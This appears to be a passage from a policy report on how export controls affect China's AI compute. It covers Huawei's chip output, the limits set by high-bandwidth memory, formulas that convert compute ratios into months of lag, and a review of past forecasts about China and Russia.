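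The missed target partly supports CSIS's view, because it shows that money alone did not persuade customers to switch. But factories and machines take years to develop, so some of the gains after 2022 may be delayed results of the earlier spending. CSIS also thinks the growth in equipment sales probably came from machines for older generations of chips, such as SMIC's 28-nanometer products, which makes those sales weak evidence about AI chips.

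Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment is better evidence of acceleration. Patel and colleagues say it rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024. But part of China's expansion still depends on foreign suppliers. Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled foreign machines before new rules took effect, and Japanese and Dutch controls have often followed American ones months later or not at all.

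The ban on selling finished AI chips to China increases demand for Huawei's chips, but the controls on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory reduce the number it can make. Supply is clearly the tighter limit in 2026, as shown by Huawei raising the 950DT's price by 20 to 50 percent in two months. Until more memory is available, extra demand will mostly raise prices and cannot increase output much. It still gives Huawei more money for research and more users to find faults in its software, which could speed up progress later in the decade.

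Relaxing the controls on Nvidia chips would take customers from Huawei, if Beijing let the chips in, while relaxing the controls on high-bandwidth memory would help Huawei directly. Beijing seems to prioritize memory, since in trade talks it asked Washington to relax the memory controls but did not ask for lithography machines.

Another reason market share is a poor measure of self-sufficiency is that the domestic share can rise while total supply falls. Suppose Chinese companies buy 900,000 H100e of foreign chips and 100,000 of domestic ones. If foreign supply then falls to 300,000 and domestic supply rises to 300,000, the domestic share goes from 10 to 50 percent, but the companies get 40 percent less computing power overall.

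Official sales also leave out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI attributes about 80 percent of China's domestic AI compute production to Huawei. If Chinese chips had half the market by computing power, Huawei would have about 40 percent. But ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese-made chips together provide only about a third of the compute that Chinese companies can use, which would put Huawei's share at about a quarter.

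The record so far supports a weaker version of CSIS's claim. The controls probably sped up the switch to domestic suppliers, but they also left Chinese companies with less computing power than they would have bought from abroad. It is too early to tell whether the first effect will outweigh the second.

### How the production forecasts compare

Estimates of Huawei's 2026 output range from a quarter of a million chips to over 5 million, largely because they answer different questions.

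| Source | Assumption | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Only Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Enough HBM for every logic die | Over 5 million |
| McGuire, December 2025 | Middle scenario | 1 million |
| McGuire, December 2025 | High scenario | 2 million |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | All sources of memory | 1.5 million |

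The figure of 5 million is Patel and colleagues' estimate of what SMIC's capacity would allow if memory were no obstacle. They expected actual output to fall in 2026. They were too pessimistic about the total because they thought that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and that slower memory was unsuitable for leading models. Huawei made the stockpile last longer and put slower memory into half of its chips.

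Patel and colleagues' estimate for Chinese HBM has held up better. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support 240,000 chips, although each uses less memory than the 910Cs they assumed. Epoch AI also used SemiAnalysis' wafer figures, so its estimate does not independently confirm theirs.

McGuire's high scenario for 2025 was 800,000 Huawei chips, slightly below the 805,000 that SemiAnalysis had already published. The scenario was supposed to be double the highest public estimate, but McGuire seems to have read SemiAnalysis's 2026 forecast as its forecast for 2025. The error made little difference to the conclusion, because even in the high scenario Huawei's computing power would be only about 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026.

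### What successful substitution would look like

The clearest sign that China is replacing foreign AI chips would be a leading Chinese developer choosing domestic chips to train its best model. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but it will use them only to run models and has no current plans to train on them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If that is true, training a large model on Chinese hardware is already possible. The evidence would be stronger if the model matched the best Chinese ones and other developers did the same.

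Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. Purchases inside China are not a reliable guide to what buyers prefer, because Beijing restricts the H200. Foreign customers are freer to choose, and in November 2026 a cluster of Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in southern China began serving them (ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026)). The project cost about $150 million, enough for at most 4,000 of the chips at September's price, so it is still a small trial.

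If the effort were succeeding, Huawei's output would also keep growing in 2027 without the foreign stockpile, while prices fell and China's total compute grew at least as fast as the world's. すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to present its own HBM design at a conference in February 2027, but a design does not show that Chinese factories can make it in large numbers. A better test will come soon afterwards, when independent engineers can take apart a 960DT and see who made its memory.

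## How to forecast the effect of a shock

A government usually wants to know how many months a shock will delay an AI program. Taking apart a Huawei chip can show who made its memory, but not how long the delay will be. For hardware, a short formula converts the number of chips lost into months of delay. A country's AI models fall behind by much less than its hardware does, so a forecast also has to account for what the country can copy, download or rent.

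### From a compute ratio to a delay

Suppose the leading country's compute grows by a factor of g every year and a second country has 1/k of the leader's compute. At some point in the past, the leader had the amount that the second country has now. If that was τ years ago, the leader's compute has since grown by a factor of g^τ, which must equal k. Taking logarithms gives the hardware lag in years:

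τ = ln k / ln g

The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 percent, so k is 7.2. For g, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The lag is the natural logarithm of 7.2 divided by that of 2.5, which is 1.97 / 0.92, or about 2.2 years.

Because the formula is logarithmic, the delay depends only on the share of its chips a country loses. Losing half sets it back ln 2 / ln g years, or about nine months, and losing a tenth sets it back about six weeks.

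The answer depends heavily on which growth rate the forecaster chooses.

| What is growing | Growth per year (g) | Lag when k is 7.2 | Delay from losing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 2.2 years | 9 months |
| World AI compute since 2022 | 3.3 | 1.7 years | 7 months |
| Compute for leading training runs | 4.2 | 1.4 years | 6 months |
| Capacity for running AI agents, past year | 4.6 | 1.3 years | 5 months |

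The lag is shorter when growth is faster because the leader passed the follower's present level more recently. The last row uses an index from Epoch AI that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. China's share would probably be different on that index, so applying 7.2 there gives only a rough guide.

The formula also shows which unknowns matter most. For example, Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China. Publicly alleged smuggling accounts for nearly 300,000 H100e, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, so legal purchases and domestic production supplied roughly 1.2 million. China's total was therefore between 1.5 and 2.8 million. The high end is 1.9 times the low end, which moves the hardware lag by about eight months.

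Rented chips add more uncertainty. King's estimate for rentals ranges from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lag differs by nineteen months depending on which end of that range is added to the 1.2 million and Epoch AI's median for smuggling. A good count of rentals would therefore help a forecaster more than a better estimate of smuggling.

Export controls explain only part of a hardware lag of 2.2 years, since China would have had less compute than the United States even without them. In testimony to a House committee, Chan blames the shortage on the controls, weaker domestic chips and far less access to capital. Two figures in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which defends a forecasting group's scenario for the next few years, help to separate these causes. *Why America Wins* estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites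 reports that those companies were spending a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. Together these figures imply that American companies were getting 6.4 times as much compute (4 × 1.6), which amounts to a lag of two years. The higher price accounts for only six months of that lag. The controls' full effect is probably larger, because some Chinese companies would have spent more if they could have bought better chips.

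### When growth slows

If a shock reduces the second country's yearly growth from g to h, the lag after t years is

τ = (ln k + t × (ln g − ln h)) / ln g

If g is 2.5 and h is 1.5, the lag grows by 0.56 years, or nearly seven months, each year. After three years, China's lag would have grown from 2.2 years to 3.8. A one-time loss of half the chips would add more to the lag than this for the first sixteen months, and less after that.

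These figures measure how long ago the leader had as much compute as the follower has now. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level is much longer. A country that has 1/7.2 of the leader's compute and grows 1.5-fold a year needs ln 7.2 / ln 1.5 = 4.9 years. The two measures agree only when both countries grow at the same rate, so a country can be two years behind the leader and still need five years to reach the leader's current level.

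### Why models are only months behind

The observed lag of Chinese models, three months in December 2026 and seven on Epoch AI's average since 2023, is far below 26 months.

Better algorithms explain much of the difference. If they make each chip a times as productive every year, and both countries get them at the same time, the lag becomes

τ = ln k / (ln g + ln a)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a is about 3.5, which cuts the lag from 26 months to 11. Their 95 percent interval for a is about 2 to 37, so the lag could be from 5 to 15 months.

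This assumes that new methods spread immediately. AI Futures Project argues that they leak quickly, because developers can learn a lot by talking to a rival's model, reading papers about it and hiring its researchers. If the follower got each method six months late, the lag would grow by about three and a half months.

Imitation also saves compute because a follower can skip experiments that the leader has already shown to be useless. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of a developer's research compute and experiments take the rest. A follower that needed only half as many experiments could build the same model with 55 percent of the compute, which would cut its hardware lag by almost eight months. Developers find better algorithms through experiments, so this saving overlaps with the previous one, and a forecaster shouldn't subtract both in full.

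A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. This can transfer skills for a small fraction of the original cost, but it requires access to the leader's model. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation.

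For countries with very few chips, published models and methods matter most. Suppose Russia had 10,000 H100e, nearly twice as many as Britain's Isambard-AI. The United States would have about 1,400 times as many, and Russia's hardware lag would be eight years. Even with shared algorithms, the formula gives a lag of more than three years. Yet on a test of short coding tasks, Sberbank's GigaChat 4 matched an American score from one year earlier. A Russian company that starts from Alibaba's Qwen lags by as much as Qwen does, plus the time it takes to adapt the model, so Russia's own stock of chips has little effect on the lag.

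National totals also don't show how many projects share the chips. AI Futures Project assumed that China would put 10 percent of the world's compute into one project, while the leading American project would have 15 to 20 percent, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. That gives a hardware lag of five to nine months, or two to four months if the projects share algorithms. Chinese companies have not merged their efforts, but each can devote a larger share of its own chips to training its best model.

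The remaining difference may come from the tests. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months and 8 points behind closed ones on its capability index since January 2026. It also finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take about seven months rather than four. The leaders may have improved faster than usual in 2026, or the timing of a few releases may have shortened the measured lag.

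As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, release dates affect the measured lag between countries because models arrive in jumps. If the leader scores 140 in January and 150 in July, and the follower scores 145 in October, the follower is nine months behind the leader's weaker model and three months behind its stronger one. Fitting a smooth line to each country's scores, which scaling01 prefers, would put the lag at about six months.

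Nobody can measure all these corrections separately, so the formula is more reliable for changes than for levels. A forecaster should start from the observed lag in models and add the change the shock would cause. With shared algorithms, doubling k adds just under four months to the lag.

### Slower compute and the length of tasks

Whitfill and colleagues' model of compute slowdowns has a stricter view of algorithms. In their model, the length of task that an AI agent can complete depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Developers improve those algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. In the long run this gives

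growth in task length = γ × (1 + r) × growth in compute

A 1 percent rise in training compute raises task length by γ percent, and a 1 percent rise in experimental compute raises efficiency by r percent. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for r, so task length should grow slightly more slowly than compute.

To test part of this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The algorithms within a family are nearly the same, so any difference should come from compute. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and tests. The evidence covers only two families, and the gains seemed to level off among the largest models.

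A forecast based on OpenAI's own projection of its compute has agents completing month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. Harder tasks are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute are diminishing, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

A follower can do better than this if it gets its algorithms from the leader. Suppose task length doubles every seven months while compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and a shock then cuts a country's compute growth to 1.5-fold. The doubling time rises to about sixteen months if the country has to develop its own algorithms, but only to about nine if it can use everything the leader discovers. In the second case, its models fall further behind the leader's by less than three months a year, while its hardware falls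 further behind by nearly seven. A chip ban would therefore do much more damage if leading developers stopped publishing their methods.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) also finds that long forecasts depend much more on the growth rate than on the starting level. Its example starts from OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that could complete 39-minute tasks with a 50 percent success rate. Reaching month-long tasks would require about eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. Halving the starting level would add one doubling, or seven months, while making each doubling take 50 percent longer would add 2.4 years.

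The largest objection is that AI may soon do most AI research itself. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research keep speeding up progress without more chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, judges that models cannot yet build their successors without people but may be close to doing so. AI Futures Project expects compute to remain a strong limit even then. In its model, multiplying the research workforce by 1,000 speeds up progress only 25-fold. If that is right, a country short of chips could fall behind faster than in the past, because it would need chips both to run its AI researchers and to run their experiments.

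### Supply shocks and policy scenarios

A different kind of model estimates how much a whole economy depends on chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and modeled a shock to Taiwan and a separation of the Chinese and U.S. economies.

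The tables capture indirect dependence. Suppose a carmaker spends 1 percent of its revenue on chips and 10 percent on electronic parts, whose makers spend 20 percent of their revenue on chips. The carmaker's true exposure is 3 percent, with 1 percent coming from the chips it buys directly and 2 percent from those in the parts. China's large electronics industry probably explains much of its higher exposure.

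Losses can be smaller than exposure suggests, because companies can use stockpiles, redesign products or pay more for the chips that remain. A 2022 industry study, described in Ground News' *Secret Report Warned Taiwan Chip Loss Would Rival Great Depression*, projected that losing Taiwan's chips would reduce output by 16 percent in China and 11 percent in the United States. China's projected loss is about 1.5 times that of the United States, although the two studies may not have modeled the same shock.

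Neither ratio is a good predictor of the effect on AI programs, because losing Taiwan's factories would hurt Nvidia much more than Huawei. If a blockade stopped American compute from growing for a year while China's still grew 1.5-fold, k would fall from 7.2 to 4.8. China could suffer the larger economic loss and still narrow the gap in AI compute.

For policy shocks, Rhodium Group's scenarios are more useful because they compare American compute with all the compute Chinese companies can use, including rented chips. In one scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent through large American cloud providers. In the other, Washington enforces controls on renting and smuggling, and withdraws the H200 licenses. The last two columns convert the group's ratios for 2030, assuming g stays at 2.5 and a at 3.5.

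| American policy | Growth of Chinese chip production | Ratio in 2030 | Hardware lag | Lag with shared algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised renting | Strong | 3 | 1.2 years | 6 months |
| Supervised renting | Weak | 5 | 1.8 years | 9 months |
| Strict enforcement | Strong | 5 | 1.8 years | 9 months |
| Strict enforcement | Weak | 17 | 3.1 years | 16 months |

Strict enforcement adds seven months to the last column if Chinese factories do badly, but only three if they do well. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

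In the nearer term, Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to raise the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. This would add nine months to the hardware lag but only about four to the model lag. Starting from a lag of three or four months, China's models would then be seven or eight months behind, close to the upper limit in Ahmed's warning.

### How earlier forecasts did

*Invading Ukraine has upended Russia's A.I. ambitions* (Vanian, 2022) collected experts' predictions a month after the invasion. A year later, *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard* (Urusov, 2023) focused on servers and processors. More recent examples are the AI Futures Project's assumptions about China and a forecast of China's new compute in 2026 by Erich Grunewald, who helped produce the CNAS estimate of smuggling.

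| Forecast | Record to December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions will cause a deep recession in Russia (2022) | Growth about 6 points lower in 2022, no clear effect in 2023–24 | Too pessimistic after the first year |
| Russia's loss of IT workers will grow (2022) | At least 100,000 left that year and stayed away | Right |
| Russians will find open-source work harder to use (2022) | Most Russian AI products start from open-weight models | Wrong |
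| Russian computing power will keep decreasing (2023) | Imports much lower, but new servers still arrive | Right about imports, probably wrong about the total |
| Chip smuggling to China will grow (CNAS, 2023) | Hundreds of thousands of chips | Right |
| The US will have 75 percent of compute and China 15 | 72 and 10 percent | Close |
| China will lag by 3 to 6 months | 3 to 7 months on most measures | Right so far |
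| China will begin pooling most of its chips in 2026 | Leading companies still compete | Wrong so far |
| Legal H200s will be 60 percent of China's new compute in 2026 | Probably under 10 percent | Wrong |

Urusov's technical argument has held up well. He saw little chance that Russian companies could replace foreign server processors, and in October 2026 Russia still had no GPUs of its own. He also expected Chinese chipmakers to obey American sanctions because they feared for their own supplies. That may be right for large manufacturers, but hundreds of small trading companies registered in China had less to lose. Urusov did not think parallel imports could close the gap, and they haven't. But he wrongly inferred that the total would shrink because the inflow had fallen.

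The experts in Vanian's article were right that Russia would be the weaker partner in any deal with China. Some of them expected Huawei and Chinese cloud companies to gain customers in Russia. In AI, China's more important contribution turned out to be models that anyone can download. Russian users need no contract for these models, but they also have no one to bargain with.

AI Futures Project estimated the lag well partly because it assumed a concentration of Chinese chips that has not happened. The estimate most likely held up anyway because leaked algorithms and imitation helped Chinese developers more than the scenario allowed. The project also gave China too large a share of compute. Its figures imply a compute ratio of 5, and replacing that with 7.2 adds almost five months to the hardware lag. A forecast can therefore be right about the lag today and still mislead about what would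 happen if, for example, developers stopped publishing.

Grunewald's errors also offset each other. He expected China to acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, like the similar B200, his central estimate is 800,000 H100 equivalents. He expected 480,000 of these to come from H200s and the other 320,000 from smuggling and Huawei. Nvidia's licensed sales in the third quarter came to only about 80,000 H200s, while Huawei alone is making about 880,000 H100 equivalents. The total was within his range, but he overestimated H200 sales and underestimated Huawei's production.

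### Why the forecasts missed

The H200 forecast failed mainly because it depended on several decisions going the same way. Washington had to license the chips, Beijing had to admit them, and Nvidia had to keep shipping. *The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026) reports that the United States had approved sales to ten large Chinese firms in May but that the deals were still waiting for Chinese clearance. If three independent steps each have a 70 percent chance of happening, the chance that all three happen is only 34 percent.

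Targets also respond to shocks, usually by using a gap in the rule or an option the forecaster missed. Grunewald, like SemiAnalysis, was right that Huawei would be short of high-bandwidth memory but underestimated how far the company could work around the shortage. A response can also reduce the target's compute, as when Beijing refused to let in most H200s.

Other errors came from events that neither side controlled. Nobody interviewed in March 2022 could have known that ChatGPT would appear that November or that Chinese companies would later release free models worth building on. Forecasters can't predict such events individually, but they can widen their ranges to allow for substitutes that might appear. The forecasts for Russia and for Huawei's output all underestimated substitution, which suggests that forecasters should usually extend their ranges toward smaller delays.

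### A procedure for the next shock

1. Decide what to forecast. Hardware, the country's best model and the number of people who can use AI may all suffer different delays. State whether the delay looks back or forward.
2. Estimate the path without the shock. This means choosing a growth rate and asking how much of the planned spending or construction would really have happened. Russia's original AI budget and the Gulf's $2.5 trillion of pledges would both be poor starting points.
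3. List every source of compute, including domestic production, legal imports, smuggling and renting. Give each one a range, and estimate how much the shock removes and how much the other sources could replace.
4. Decide whether the loss happens once or continues every year, and use the matching formula.
5. For models, include shared algorithms and add the result to the lag already observed. Then ask whether the country could simply download a model.
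6. Give a separate probability to each government or company decision on which the outcome depends.

One example is the American rule of November 2026 on rented compute. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have about 2.8 million H100e, of which 1 million is rented abroad. If the rule ended half of that renting and nothing replaced it, China's hardware would be delayed by less than three months and its models by about one. If it ended all renting, the delay would be about six months for hardware and two and a half for models. If the rule has a 60 percent chance of surviving and working for a year, the average delay in models is about one month, but there is a 40 percent chance of almost no effect. Because the rule also blocks future rentals, a forecast for 2028 or later would need the growth formula and would produce a larger delay.

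Some evidence will arrive long before the next generation of models.

| Early indicator | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Server prices and delivery times compared with those in the United States | Whether supply is tightening |
| Import approvals in the buyer's country | Whether licensed chips will arrive |
| Gaps between two countries' records of the same trade | Whether smuggling is growing |
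| Chipmakers' memory orders and wafer starts | How many chips will be ready about five months later |
| New cooling equipment in satellite images | Whether large data centers are about to open |
| The terms on which developers release open-weight models | Whether followers can keep downloading |

Prices respond to a shock first, and models change last. A company that loses access to new chips can keep training on its old ones for a year or more. A ban on chipmaking machines takes even longer to affect models, because it has to limit factories before it reduces the supply of chips. Unchanged test scores six months after such a ban therefore provide very little evidence about whether it will work.
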